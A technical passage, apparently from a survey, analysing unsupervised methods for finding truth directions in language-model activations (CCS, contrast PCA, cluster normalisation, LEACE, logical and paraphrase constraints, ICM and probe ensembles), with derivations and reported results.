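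x⁺ − x⁻ = 2yT + 2yrD

The table shows the effect on invented differences, with D set to zero.

| Review | Added word | Along T | Along C, whole-dataset means | Along C, cluster means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | Banana | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Unfavourable | Banana | −2 | 6 | 0 |
| Favourable | Shed | 2 | −6 | 0 |
| Unfavourable | Shed | −2 | −6 | 0 |

If we subtract whole-dataset means, contrast PCA would return C, because the differences vary nine times as much along C as along T. Subtracting cluster means instead leaves only the variation along T.

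The method keeps D, the combination of truth and the added word, because D carries information about truth. But a probe along D classifies the "Banana" reviews correctly and the "Shed" reviews incorrectly, so its overall accuracy is 50%. If D is longer than T, contrast PCA will return D even after perfect clustering.

The method also assumes that the average of a pair contains no information about the correct answer. *Cluster-norm* reports that this seems to hold in practice but may need further investigation. There is reason to doubt it, because both texts contain the same review, and the model may represent the review's sentiment whichever answer follows. That would add a term yE to both activations, and it would survive the averaging:

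m = rR + yE

If E is large, the algorithm may put favourable and unfavourable reviews in different clusters. If it does, every pair in a cluster has the same correct answer, and subtracting the cluster's means completely removes the truth signal from the activations.

### Where clustering helped

*Cluster-norm* tested the method mainly on Mistral-7B, using activations from three-quarters of the way through the model. The researchers trained on 70% of each dataset and tested on the rest. They used cluster normalisation only in training and normalised the test set as a whole, because new data may not fit the clusters found in training. The figures are average accuracies, in per cent, for classifying the sentiment of film reviews.

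| Distractor | Method | Whole-dataset normalisation | Cluster normalisation | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53 | 77 | 94 |
| Random words | Contrast PCA | 51 | 81 | 94 |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56 | 77 | 85 |
| Alice's stated opinion | Contrast PCA | 68 | 69 | 85 |

With random words, cluster normalisation closed 59% of the gap to the supervised probe for CCS and 70% for contrast PCA. Plots of the differences fit the derivation. The top component separated the two words under whole-dataset normalisation, while under cluster normalisation it separated favourable from unfavourable reviews.

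This was an easy case for the clustering algorithm. The added word ends the text, and the researchers read the activations at the last token, so the averages very likely form two clear groups. Alice's opinion comes earlier in the prompt, and its results are harder to interpret. CCS improved by 21 points and contrast PCA by only one. *Cluster-norm* attributes the improvement to the removal of her opinion, but most of the failed CCS runs had given near-random answers, not answers that matched her opinion. Cluster normalisation may have helped them in another way, such as by making training more stable.

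The researchers repeated both experiments on Gemma-7B, Llama-3-8B, Pythia-6.9B, Phi-2 and Phi-3. Cluster normalisation usually helped with random words. It helped less with Alice's opinion, and made the probes worse on Phi-2. The experiment with an unstated opinion could not test the method, because CCS was already accurate without normalisation.

Cluster normalisation did not make the probes less sensitive to the prompt. With the default, "literal" and "professor" prompts, it changed the average accuracy of CCS by at most one point and did not change that of contrast PCA. The derivation predicts this because every pair in a dataset had the same instructions, which left no groups to separate. *Cluster-norm* suggests that the prompt changes the kind of knowledge the model represents, which relates to simulated beliefs.

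In 2026, Canavan and colleagues tried the method on Llama 3.1 8B, using their maths problems with a professor's answer in the prompt. It did not appreciably improve the accuracy of either CCS or contrast PCA. They do not explain why, but the distractor may not have divided the averages into groups, which clustering needs in order to remove it. Maths problems differ in many ways, and whether the professor agrees with the first or the second solution may have little effect on how similar two averages are.

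### Linear erasure

If a researcher can label a distractor, there is no need to look for clusters. *LEACE* (short for least-squares concept erasure) gives a formula that removes all linear information about a labelled concept while changing the activations as little as possible. For a concept with two values, let δ be the difference between the two groups' means, Σ the covariance matrix of the activations and μ their overall mean. Each activation x becomes

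x′ = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

The fraction measures how far x lies along Σ⁻¹δ, the direction that best classifies the concept. The formula then moves x along δ, the direction in which the two groups differ on average, so that all activations end up at the same position along Σ⁻¹δ.

The paper gives an example in which each activation has two numbers. The first, x₁, is +1 or −1 at random. The second is x₂ = x₁ + z, where z is the concept to erase and is also +1 or −1 at random. Setting x₂ to zero would erase z, with a mean squared change of 2. LEACE instead replaces x₂ with x₁, which also erases z but halves the change, because it keeps the part of x₂ that doesn't depend on z.

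Mean subtraction gives the two groups the same mean but keeps the variation within each, whereas LEACE removes all variation along one direction. LEACE can process a text without knowing which group it belongs to, but this helps little here because the researcher always knows the answer word. For concepts with known labels, the LEACE paper derives an even smaller edit, which subtracts each group's mean and adds back the overall mean. Burns and colleagues did the same, except that they did not add back the overall mean.

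Stricter erasure of the answer word does not stop the leak. The combination sr averages zero among both the "positive" and the "negative" texts, so LEACE leaves it in place. Erasing the added word doesn't help either, because R already cancels within pairs and sr is uncorrelated with r. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, give the simplest example. If a representation stores only the exclusive-or of two independent coin tosses, it contains no information about either toss alone, but anyone who knows one toss can work out the other. A researcher with contrast pairs always knows the answer word, so sr reveals the distractor. To remove sr, LEACE would have to erase the information about which of the four combinations of answer word and added word a text contains.

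Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, used LEACE instead of mean subtraction for both CCS and contrast PCA. They had trained their models to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice and to make systematic errors when it named Bob. On Bob's hard questions, they took the gap between a probe that had learned Bob's errors and one trained on correct answers, and measured how much of it each method closed. CCS and contrast PCA both closed 54% when trained on Alice's easy questions. When trained on questions of every difficulty with both names, CCS closed only 15% and contrast PCA 36%. The name is the same in both texts of a pair, so a leak could explain the drop, but so could the harder questions in the mixed data.

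VINC-S, a later extension of contrast PCA from EleutherAI, uses LEACE to erase information about which paraphrase of a question and which answer each activation comes from. Its developers found only small improvements overall, and they varied the terms of the objective, so their results do not show what the erasure contributed.

### Distractors that are correlated with truth

The added words and Alice's stated opinions were random, so erasing them need not affect the information about truth in the activations. But real distractors are often related to truth. For example, what most people believe is usually true.

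He and colleagues prove that a distractor correlated with truth cannot be cleanly erased. If a linear score separates true statements from false ones and has the same average with and without the distractor, it must still depend on the distractor among statements with the same truth value. Equalising the averages without this dependence removes the linear signal for truth.

Suppose that 80% of the statements an expert endorses are true, compared with 20% of the others, and that a probe scores true statements one point above false ones in both groups. The average score is then 0.6 points higher for endorsed statements, simply because more of them are true. To equalise the averages, erasure has to lower the score of every endorsed statement by 0.6 points relative to the others. This biases the probe against endorsed statements. An endorsed true statement now scores only 0.4 points above an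 unendorsed false one, while an unendorsed true statement scores 1.6 points above an endorsed false one.

He and colleagues studied embeddings of images (the vectors that vision models compute from them), not language models. In one dataset of chest X-rays, 88% of the images with a chest tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. After LEACE had erased the tubes from the embeddings, classifiers could still detect them among patients with the same diagnosis, and the linear signal for the diagnosis was weaker. *LEACE* contains a similar result for text. Erasing gender from the embeddings of short biographies lowered the accuracy of predicting professions only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But a profession classifier retrained on the erased embeddings still had a gap of 0.158 between its success rates for women and men in the same profession, compared with 0.198 before erasure.

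He and colleagues propose a version of LEACE that equalises the averages separately within each diagnosis. On the X-rays, this recovered most of the lost signal. The equivalent for truth probing would be to erase a distractor separately among true statements and among false ones, but that requires the labels that unsupervised methods are meant to avoid using.

### How mean subtraction can remove truth

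The answer word is also a distractor that can be correlated with truth. If "Yes" is the correct answer to most questions, most "Yes" texts are true, and subtracting their mean activation removes part of the truth signal. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* points out that Burns and colleagues could not have noticed this, because all their datasets were balanced. Balancing a dataset requires labels, so their experiments were not fully unsupervised.

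Let q be the share of questions whose correct answer is "Yes". Along the truth direction, the difference within a pair is 2y, which averages 2(2q − 1). Subtracting this average leaves 4(1 − q) when the answer is "Yes" and −4q when it is "No". The variance of the difference is therefore 4q(1 − q) times its value when the answers are balanced (q = 1/2), which is the factor given in the discussion of salience.

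| Share of "Yes" answers | Difference if "Yes" | Difference if "No" | Truth variance that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.8 | −3.2 | 0.64 |
| 90% | 0.4 | −3.6 | 0.36 |
| 99% | 0.04 | −3.96 | 0.04 |
| 100% | 0 | none | 0 |

This can harm the probe in two ways. First, it can leave the cut-off in the wrong place. At 90%, the "Yes" questions lie so close to zero that a little noise can push them to the wrong side. If the noise in the differences has a standard deviation of 1, a probe along the truth direction is 97.7% accurate on balanced data but only 66% accurate on these "Yes" questions. The subtraction moves every question by the same amount, so the probe still ranks them in the same order, and moving the cut-off would fix this.

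Imbalance between "Yes" and "No" answers also harms the search for the truth direction. Suppose truth has k times the variance of its strongest rival in a balanced dataset, and imbalance does not affect the rival. If a fraction q of the answers are "Yes", contrast PCA switches to the rival once 4q(1 − q) falls below 1/k. This happens at about 85% "Yes" answers when k is 2, and at about 97% when k is 10. At 99%, contrast PCA still finds truth only if k is more than 25.

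Cluster normalisation makes this problem worse because answers must be balanced within every cluster. A cluster of five pairs drawn at random from a balanced dataset keeps 80% of the truth variance on average, but one in 16 such clusters has the same answer for all five pairs and keeps none. If the clusters follow topics, and some topics contain mostly true claims, even large clusters on those topics will lose truth variance.

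### Measured effects of imbalance

*Ground-Truth Label Imbalance* tested CCS on datasets from the original study after removing some of the questions that had one of the two answers. Performance became considerably worse from a split of about 20/80 on IMDB film reviews and about 10/90 on the inference dataset RTE. Both accuracy and AUROC fell on IMDB. AUROC depends on how a probe ranks the examples, not on its cut-off, so the probes had also learned a worse direction. The post describes CCS as surprisingly robust on some datasets, as one would expect if truth is far more salient in some than in others.

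Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct solutions to school maths problems from 0% to 100% and measured how well the probes ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones in the test set. The formula predicts the same loss at both extremes, because truth has no variance left at either. But only the all-correct extreme harmed CCS and contrast PCA, which surprised the researchers.

A possible explanation is that the formula treats truth as having only two values. The model may represent some wrong solutions as nearly right and others as completely wrong. Truth would then vary even within a dataset of wrong solutions, and contrast PCA could find it. The model may represent correct solutions as about equally correct, which would leave much less variation. Comparing the spread of a supervised probe's scores among correct and incorrect solutions would test this.

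The same researchers also varied the proportions of safe and malicious sequences in their task with computer commands. Mostly safe data is closer to how people might use such a probe. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that learned from them exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. A supervised probe trained on simple comparisons of numbers instead, which the imbalance therefore couldn't affect, reached 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B. But it scored only 0.67 with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, where CCS could reach 0.75 on balanced data.

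Canavan and colleagues suggest guessing the labels with a weak classifier, such as direct prompting, and using the guesses to choose a more balanced training set. They add that the guesses may themselves follow a distractor.

Rewording questions can split the correct answers evenly without labels, but it would not help to isolate truth if every sequence were safe. A researcher could ask "Is this safe?" about a random half of the sequences and "Is this malicious?" about the rest, but the correct answer would then depend only on the wording. In the notation of the leak, with r now standing for the wording, y equals r on every pair, and the difference becomes 2r(T + C) + 2D. Truth and the combination of answer and wording always change together, so no unsupervised method could separate them, and normalising each wording separately would remove both.

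## Adding further consistency constraints

Negation consistency relates only the two texts in a contrast pair. Other rules relate the truth values of different statements, and a search can require a probe to satisfy them too. These extra rules are effective at ruling out arbitrary labellings, but much less effective at ruling out coherent ones that differ from the truth, such as a labelling that reflects a widely shared mistake.

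### Searching for a concept by its relations

Soon after CCS appeared, Hänni, writing for a team of six, proposed a more general version of it. The researcher writes down the relations that a concept satisfies, then looks inside the model for a feature that satisfies them. This resembles Ramsification, a philosophical method for giving meaning to the new terms in a theory. If a theory uses "electron" and "charge" without defining them, Ramsification assigns them the meanings that make as many of the theory's sentences true as possible. The theory behind CCS has only two sentences: a statement and its negation have opposite values, and those values are close to 0 or 1.

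Hänni notes that some convoluted meanings will probably always satisfy such a theory, and suggests searching only among features that the model has learned because they are useful. This would exclude coin-toss labellings, but nobody has a complete list of a model's features, so in practice the search covers every direction in the activations.

One extension requires the probe to obey all the rules of inference in a logic. For example, modus ponens infers B from A and "if A then B". This means that A, "if A then B" and "not B" cannot all be true, which suggests a loss that pushes the product

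p(A) · p(if A then B) · [1 − p(B)]

towards zero. The team had not run any of the proposed experiments when it published them. Because models may misread complicated sentences, Hänni suggested starting with a curated set, such as "and" and "or" combinations of claims about the heights of famous buildings.

Researchers had already used logical rules as losses in supervised learning. *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (2019) did so for models that judge whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it, using rules such as symmetry and transitivity. It treats agreement with human labels as one more constraint. These labels tie the rules to the intended concept, and an unsupervised search has nothing equivalent.

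### What transitivity eliminates

The Burj Khalifa is 828 metres tall, the Eiffel Tower 330 and the tower of Big Ben 96. Consider three comparisons, all of them true:

- A: the Burj Khalifa is taller than the Eiffel Tower.
- B: the Eiffel Tower is taller than Big Ben.
- C: the Burj Khalifa is taller than Big Ben.

Negation consistency requires only that each comparison and its negation get opposite labels, so it allows all 2³ = 8 labellings of the three comparisons A, B and C. Transitivity also requires C to be true if A and B are both true, and false if they are both false (ignoring ties).

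| A | B | C | Order implied, tallest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | Burj Khalifa, Eiffel Tower, Big Ben |
| True | True | False | None |
| True | False | True | Burj Khalifa, Big Ben, Eiffel Tower |
| True | False | False | Big Ben, Burj Khalifa, Eiffel Tower |
| False | True | True | Eiffel Tower, Burj Khalifa, Big Ben |
| False | True | False | Eiffel Tower, Big Ben, Burj Khalifa |
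| False | False | True | None |
| False | False | False | Big Ben, Eiffel Tower, Burj Khalifa |

Transitivity eliminates two labellings, and only one of the remaining six is correct.

With more data, the constraint rules out a much larger share of random labellings. A random labelling has a 75% chance of satisfying the constraint for one triple of buildings, but only a 0.75²⁰ chance, or about 0.3%, of satisfying it for 20 separate triples. Comparing every pair among ten buildings gives 45 comparisons with about 35 trillion negation-consistent labellings, of which only 3.6 million correspond to a ranking.

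Checking transitivity on any number of triples cannot rule out a false but coherent ranking. For example, alphabetical order puts Big Ben first, the Burj Khalifa second and the Eiffel Tower third. A probe that treated this as the order of height would mislabel comparisons B and C but never violate transitivity.

Whether a transitivity check can detect a planted distractor depends on how the distractor varies. Suppose "Banana" or "Shed" follows each comparison at random, and a probe answers "Yes" whenever the word is "Banana". Its labels are then random, and a few dozen triples would be enough to reveal violations of transitivity. But if all three comparisons in a triple end with the same word, the probe labels them all true or all false, and either labelling gives a valid ranking. Reversing the third comparison, to "Big Ben is taller than the Burj Khalifa", would make the probe detectable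 again, because three identical labels would then form a cycle.

### From rules of inference to probabilities

Rules of inference apply to statements that are either true or false, whereas a probe outputs probabilities. If a model has no information about the three buildings, it might give each of the six rankings a probability of 1/6, so that each comparison has a probability of ½. The transitivity loss p(A) · p(B) · [1 − p(C)] is then 0.125, so it penalises the model even though these probabilities are coherent.

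Hänni acknowledges that there is no obvious way to extend logical rules to intermediate values, unless those values are probabilities. In that case, beliefs are coherent if some probability distribution over possible worlds gives every statement its probability. This requires certainties to have a probability of 1, contradictions to have a probability of 0, and every pair of statements to satisfy

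P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B)

For the ignorant model, this gives ½ = 1/6 + 1/3. Transitivity becomes the weaker condition P(C) ≥ P(A) + P(B) − 1, which the model also satisfies.

The axioms of probability hold in every possible world, so they cannot identify the actual one. For example, a probe would satisfy them all if it labelled every statement, however complex, by whether it would be true in a world where the heights of buildings follow the alphabetical order of their names. The axioms therefore rule out only incoherent labellings.

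This reduction is still useful if some labels are available. Identifying the correct labelling of 45 comparisons takes 45 bits of information under negation consistency alone, but only about 22 once transitivity has ruled out every labelling that isn't a ranking. In Hänni's description, looking for statements that fit together follows the coherence theory of truth, and adding a few known facts, such as "2 + 2 = 4", brings in the correspondence theory, on which a statement is true if it matches the world.

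The same limit applies to targets other than truth. Hänni also suggests finding a model's preferences by searching for a feature that obeys the axioms of expected utility theory, but the expected value of any quantity obeys them. For example, if a model can estimate the expected rainfall under two plans, ranking the plans by expected rainfall satisfies the axioms as well as ranking them by preference does. To address this, Hänni suggests prompting or fine-tuning the model to make its preferences more salient, which means that the constraints alone would not decide the result.

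### Using conjunctions to fix the sign

Reversing every label turns the correct ranking of the buildings into the order Big Ben, Eiffel Tower, Burj Khalifa. This order also satisfies transitivity, so the transitivity constraint doesn't resolve the sign ambiguity.

Conjunctions do, because reversal turns "and" into "or". The conjunction of the true comparison A and the false claim "Big Ben is taller than the Eiffel Tower" is false, but the reversed labels make it "true" even though one of its parts is "false". With probabilities, reversal replaces each P with 1 − P, and the right-hand side of the law above becomes

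[1 − P(A and B)] + [1 − P(A and not B)] = 2 − P(A)

The left-hand side becomes 1 − P(A). If a probe obeys the law exactly, its reversal therefore violates the law by 1 for every pair of statements.

In *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* (2023), Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang used conjunctive logic to make CCS fully unsupervised. Even if the model handles "and" imperfectly, a researcher could determine the sign of the direction by joining many pairs of statements from opposite ends of it and taking a majority vote. If each conjunction lands at the correct end 75% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of 21 conjunctions gives the right sign more than 99% of the time. Voting doesn't help if the model makes systematic errors with "and".

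*CCS on compound sentences*, a blog post, provides some evidence about how well models handle such sentences. It reports tests of CCS on two 70-billion-parameter Llama models, using answers to TruthfulQA questions. The compound statements claim either that two answers are both correct or that at least one of them is. The figures are mean accuracies in per cent. The CCS probes were trained only on single answers, while each supervised probe was trained on the kind of statement it was tested on.

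| Model | Statements | Random probe | CCS | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Single | 60 | 76 | 98 |
| Llama 2 | "And" | 58 | 75 | 97 |
| Llama 2 | "Or" | 56 | 64 | 97 |
| Llama 3 | Single | 65 | 76 | 98 |
| Llama 3 | "And" | 57 | 75 | 97 |
| Llama 3 | "Or" | 55 | 61 | 97 |

CCS did almost as well on conjunctions as on single answers, but much worse on disjunctions. The post suggests this is because "or" sometimes means "one but not both". That can't be the whole explanation, because the supervised probes recovered the intended labels from the same activations.

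*Probing the Geometry of Truth* found a similar pattern in Llama-3.1-8B. Supervised probes trained on single statements did better than chance on both conjunctions and disjunctions, but noticeably better on conjunctions for three of the topics. A constraint helps only if the model's representation of truth satisfies it. If the model misclassifies "or" statements, forcing a probe to classify them correctly could push the probe away from the truth direction.

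The blog post proposes, but does not test, adding new terms to the CCS loss. The one for conjunctions is

[p(A and B) − p(A) · p(B)]²

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the two statements are independent. For the model that has no information about the buildings, the product for comparisons A and B is ¼, but the probability that both are true is 1/6, because only one of the six rankings satisfies both. CCS training pushes the outputs towards 0 or 1, and the discrepancy disappears as they approach those values.

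### Testing both polarities

Another possible constraint combines negation within the statement with the "Yes" and "No" answers. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2025) uses it only to check CCS probes after training. The statements come in pairs, one harmful and one safe, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields". In some pairs, the two statements differ only by the word "not". Adding "Yes" or "No" after each statement gives four texts per pair.

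Let p⁺ and p⁻ be the probe's outputs for one statement followed by "Yes" and "No", and q⁺ and q⁻ its outputs for the opposite statement. The contradiction index is

p⁺q⁺ + p⁻q⁻

The first score is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. A second score, polar consistency, measures whether accepting one statement goes with rejecting the other, so that p⁺ is close to q⁻ and p⁻ to q⁺.

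The table shows the contradiction index of four ideal probes on comparison A and its negation, "The Burj Khalifa is not taller than the Eiffel Tower".

| What the probe tracks | A: "Yes", "No" | Not A: "Yes", "No" | Contradiction index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Falsehood | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Truth of the unnegated claim | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| Whether "Yes" goes with an affirmative statement | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |

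The index detects the probe that tracks the unnegated claim. Ordinary CCS allows this probe because the probe's outputs for "Yes" and "No" are always opposite. The index does not detect the reversed probe. In a simulated example from the paper, the index is 0.17 for a probe that favours the safe statements and 0.20 for one that favours the harmful statements.

The probe in the last row also goes undetected, although it depends only on whether the statement contains "not". As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this changed the contradiction index by 0.32 on average, compared with a difference of 0.07 between the two ways of constructing the pairs. They conclude that the scores reflect real polarity, but removing "not" would disrupt a probe for negation just as much as a probe for truth.

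The probe's accuracy is evidence that it detects more than negation. The main analysis includes only layers where the probe separated harmful from safe statements with at least 62.5% accuracy, whereas classifying by the presence of "not" would give about 53% on the dataset built from negations. Selecting layers this way requires labels. Even in the larger models' layers where accuracy was at least 75%, the median contradiction index was 0.41, not far below the 0.5 that a probe would get by outputting 0.5 for every text.

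### Paraphrase invariance and VINC-S

Rewording a statement shouldn't change whether it is true. "The Eiffel Tower is shorter than the Burj Khalifa" means the same as comparison A, so a truth probe should give both the same value. This constraint rules out probes that depend on wording. For example, a probe that checks whether the first building named comes first in the alphabet passes the transitivity test but gives these two sentences opposite labels. A probe for what most people believe about the buildings still satisfies the rewording constraint, because rewording a claim does not usually change who believes it.

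VINC-S, which a team from EleutherAI and elsewhere developed in spring 2023, adds this requirement to contrast PCA. The method starts with several paraphrases of each statement and of its negation. Let X and Y be the positions of the two texts in a contrast pair along a direction w of length one, each averaged over the paraphrases. The name lists the four terms that the method adds together:

- Variance, Var(X) + Var(Y), rewards directions along which different statements are spread out.
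- Invariance is minus the average variance among paraphrases of the same statement.
- Negative covariance, −2Cov(X, Y), rewards negation consistency.
- Supervision rewards a large gap between the averages of true and false statements in a trusted labelled set, if there is one.

Weighting the variance and negative covariance terms equally gives contrast PCA, and using the supervision term alone gives the mean difference. Suppose that truth places the averaged texts at ±1, with a variance of 0.1 among paraphrases, while a feature of the wording places them at ±1.5, with a variance of 3. Contrast PCA selects the wording feature, because it scores 9 and truth scores 4. Adding an invariance term, which subtracts the paraphrase variance of both texts, lowers the scores to 3 for the wording feature and 3.8 for truth, so truth is selected instead.

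Each term has the form wᵀMw for some symmetric matrix M, so the weighted total is wᵀAw, where A is the weighted sum of the four matrices. At the maximum over vectors of length one, w satisfies

Aw = λw

which makes w an eigenvector of A. Its score is wᵀAw = λ, so the best direction is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. The solution is exact and doesn't depend on a random start. But w and −w have the same score, so the team still needed labels to choose the sign.

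They tested VINC-S on the "quirky" models that make systematic errors when the prompt names Bob. The probes learned from Alice's easy questions, and the team measured their AUROC on Bob's harder ones. Averaged over all layers, with standardised paraphrases, the results were:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Best VINC-S settings | 0.648 |
| Mean difference | 0.63 |
| Contrast PCA | 0.611 |

The best settings all included the variance term and left out negation consistency. Across all layers, the negation term was harmful, although adding variance partly made up for it. At the earliest layer with a strong truth signal, almost any combination that included variance worked. Paraphrase invariance "might be slightly useful", and supervision was no better than variance. The developers had expected variance to contribute little, since truth need not be salient.

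A margin of 0.018 over the mean difference is small, especially since it comes from the best of many settings tried on the same benchmark. Another weakness is that the activations came from the answer token, a position where training had not produced the quirky models' errors. The team considered the project's empirical side "largely unsuccessful" because it gave no evidence that any method would generalise predictably better, but they think paraphrase invariance may be worth revisiting with more capable models.

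### Searching over labels instead of directions

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen and colleagues abandon directions and search for a set of labels. Their algorithm, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), adds a requirement called mutual predictability, which means that the model should be able to predict each label from all the others. It gives a set of labels D the score

U(D) = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − I(D)

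where P is the language model's probability for label yᵢ on example xᵢ, and I(D) counts the pairs of labels that contradict each other. The number α sets the balance between the two parts.

Suppose a prompt contains many comparisons of buildings' heights, all labelled except one. If the labels follow the real heights, a model that has learned those heights can predict the missing label confidently. Labels that follow an arbitrary ranking are just as consistent, but the missing one is much harder to predict from the others. Mutual predictability can therefore eliminate false rankings that transitivity allows. It is less likely to eliminate a false ranking that the model can easily infer from the labels, such as alphabetical order or one based on a popular misconception.

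The labels are also words whose meanings the model has learned, so the search can use those meanings to determine the sign. Wen and colleagues illustrate this with claims such as "honesty is more harmless than lying". The model assigns a higher probability to the correct labels for several such claims than to the reversed ones, although both sets are consistent.

There are too many possible sets to score them all, so ICM builds one gradually:

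1. Give random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label that the model considers most likely in light of the others.
3. Where two labels contradict each other, try the consistent alternatives and keep the one with the highest score.
4. Accept the new set if its score U is higher. If the score falls by Δ, accept it with probability e^(−Δ/T), where the "temperature" T declines over time.

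The last step comes from simulated annealing and lets the search recover from early mistakes. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

They tested ICM with Llama 3.1 models on maths solutions (GSM8K), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and judgements of which of two replies is more helpful and harmless (Alpaca). The figures are percentage accuracies.

| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on given labels |
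|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Alpaca | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 |

The given labels are correct answers for the first two tasks and individual annotators' judgements for Alpaca. The comparison with CCS is uneven because CCS trains only a linear probe, while ICM changes the whole model. But CCS had the advantage of using labels to choose the best layer and sign.

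Wen and colleagues also used a variant of ICM to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average it matched one trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and coding.

Logical consistency had a limited role in these results. The constraints were simple, such as that two different answers to a maths problem cannot both be correct. Removing them made the results on TruthfulQA only moderately worse. On Alpaca, however, the search without them nearly always gave every example the same label, which is easy to predict but useless. Wen and colleagues consider mutual predictability more important, and suggest that it enforces subtler kinds of consistency that general logical rules miss.

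ICM can find a concept only if it is salient to the model. To show this, the researchers generated pairs of poems in which exactly one mentioned the sun, and defined that poem as the better one. ICM did no better than guessing. No unsupervised method could have inferred this preference from an instruction to pick the better poem, so we can conclude little from the result about truth, which a prompt can at least name. *Unsupervised Elicitation* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues), a blog post about the research, adds that the original algorithm cannot handle long texts because it has to fit many examples into one prompt.

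### Simpler methods do almost as well

In 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested whether ICM's success depends on mutual predictability. They tried its simpler ingredients on the same datasets:

- Putting examples with random labels in the prompt, which shows the model the format of the task.
- Making the model's own predictions consistent before training on them.
- Bootstrapping, which uses the predictions from one round as the example labels in the next.

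On Alpaca, prompting the model with a single randomly labelled example brought its accuracy within one percentage point of that achieved with correct labels. On GSM8K, random labels raised accuracy to about 61%, compared with 68% for correct labels, and two rounds of bootstrapping helped close the gap. Fine-tuning the model on its own predictions, after they had been made consistent, almost matched fine-tuning on the given labels for Alpaca and GSM8K, but not for TruthfulQA.

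Some of ICM's accuracy on TruthfulQA may also come from information about the correct labels leaking through the consistency rule. The rule used there requires two answers to a question to have the same label exactly when their correct labels are the same. If the model recognises one false answer, the rule can reveal that other answers are false too.

Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM, even with the original code and settings. On Alpaca, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled all 256 examples. Without correct labels, a researcher would not know when to stop the search. ICM also takes a lot of compute, because each new label requires the model to reassess all the existing ones, so the compute needed grows with the square of the number of examples.

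With more than ten times as much training data, fine-tuning on correct labels improved by about 10 points, but most of the simple methods did not improve and some fell almost to chance. The researchers did not test whether ICM has the same limitation.

They also tried a linear probe based on mutual predictability, which did about as well as CCS. In hindsight this did not surprise them, because for a linear probe, making labels predictable from one another means separating the two groups by a wide margin, which the CCS confidence loss already does. The strong results for simple methods suggest that the correct answers were salient enough in these datasets that almost any reasonable method could find them.

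Canavan and colleagues tested bootstrapping, as a stand-in for ICM that needs less compute, on datasets where a salient feature competes with the intended one. On LIAR, its answers followed political leaning, as did those of most other methods. It did better on Civil Comments. When the prompt asked about sexual explicitness, bootstrapping was the only method without labels for the task whose answers clearly followed sexual explicitness instead of toxicity. They did not test more sophisticated consistency constraints, which they mention as another possible way to improve unsupervised methods.

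## Combining several probes

A search that returns only one direction can miss the one that tracks truth. In COPA, for example, the top direction tracked sentiment and the second predicted the correct answers. Ensembles use several probes instead. Researchers can average similar probes to reduce noise, let different probes vote on each question, or keep a list of candidates and choose one later. Averaging requires probes that already track the same feature, so only voting and listing address the uncertainty about which direction tracks truth.

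### Averaging out noise

Probes trained on small samples differ by chance. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) trained ten supervised probes to recognise toxic comments, each on a different 500 examples from one dataset. The average cosine similarity between probes was only 0.25. The paper concludes that the probes learned substantially different decision boundaries, but noise around a single shared direction could produce the same figure. If each probe has a similarity of 0.5 to the shared direction and the rest is independent noise, any two probes have a similarity of about 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The average of ten such probes has a similarity of about 0.88 to the shared direction.

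Averaging over random starts or paraphrases of a question gives a better estimate of whatever the probes have in common, which may be a distractor. If the runs find different features, there is no single direction to estimate. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiment with an anti-capitalist character, almost half of the CCS runs on Chinchilla gave the character's answers about companies, so a vote over random starts would have been close to a tie.

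### How a distractor wins the vote

The earlier example with two unrelated features also shows how a vote can fail. Suppose the more salient feature, at 3 or −3 along the first dimension, is a distractor, and truth lies at 1 or −1 along the second. A probe θ = (θ₁, θ₂) then gives each question the score

±3θ₁ ± θ₂

and answers according to its sign. The distractor determines the sign whenever 3|θ₁| is greater than |θ₂|. If φ is the angle between the probe's line and the first axis, this condition is tan φ < 3. For a random probe, every angle from 0 to π/2 is equally likely, so the probability of following the distractor is

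arctan(3) / (π/2) = (2/π) · arctan(3) ≈ 0.80

The same is true of these two features in a space with thousands of dimensions, because the projection of a random direction onto their plane also has a random angle.

Only one random probe in five follows truth. If the probes that follow truth all have the same sign, and so do those that follow the distractor, a majority vote follows truth with a probability of 20% for one probe, 11% for three and 1% for eleven. For 128 probes, the probability is less than one in a hundred billion.

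By the same calculation, the vote would almost certainly follow truth if truth had three times the distractor's amplitude. A vote among random probes therefore amplifies whichever feature is more salient, and a large ensemble gives the same answers as the top component of contrast PCA. Adding up the probes' scores instead of counting their votes doesn't help, because the probes that follow the distractor tend to have larger scores.

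### What a vote needs

Voting is appealing because of Condorcet's jury theorem. If each voter is right more than half the time and the voters make errors independently, the majority vote of a large enough group is almost certain to be right.

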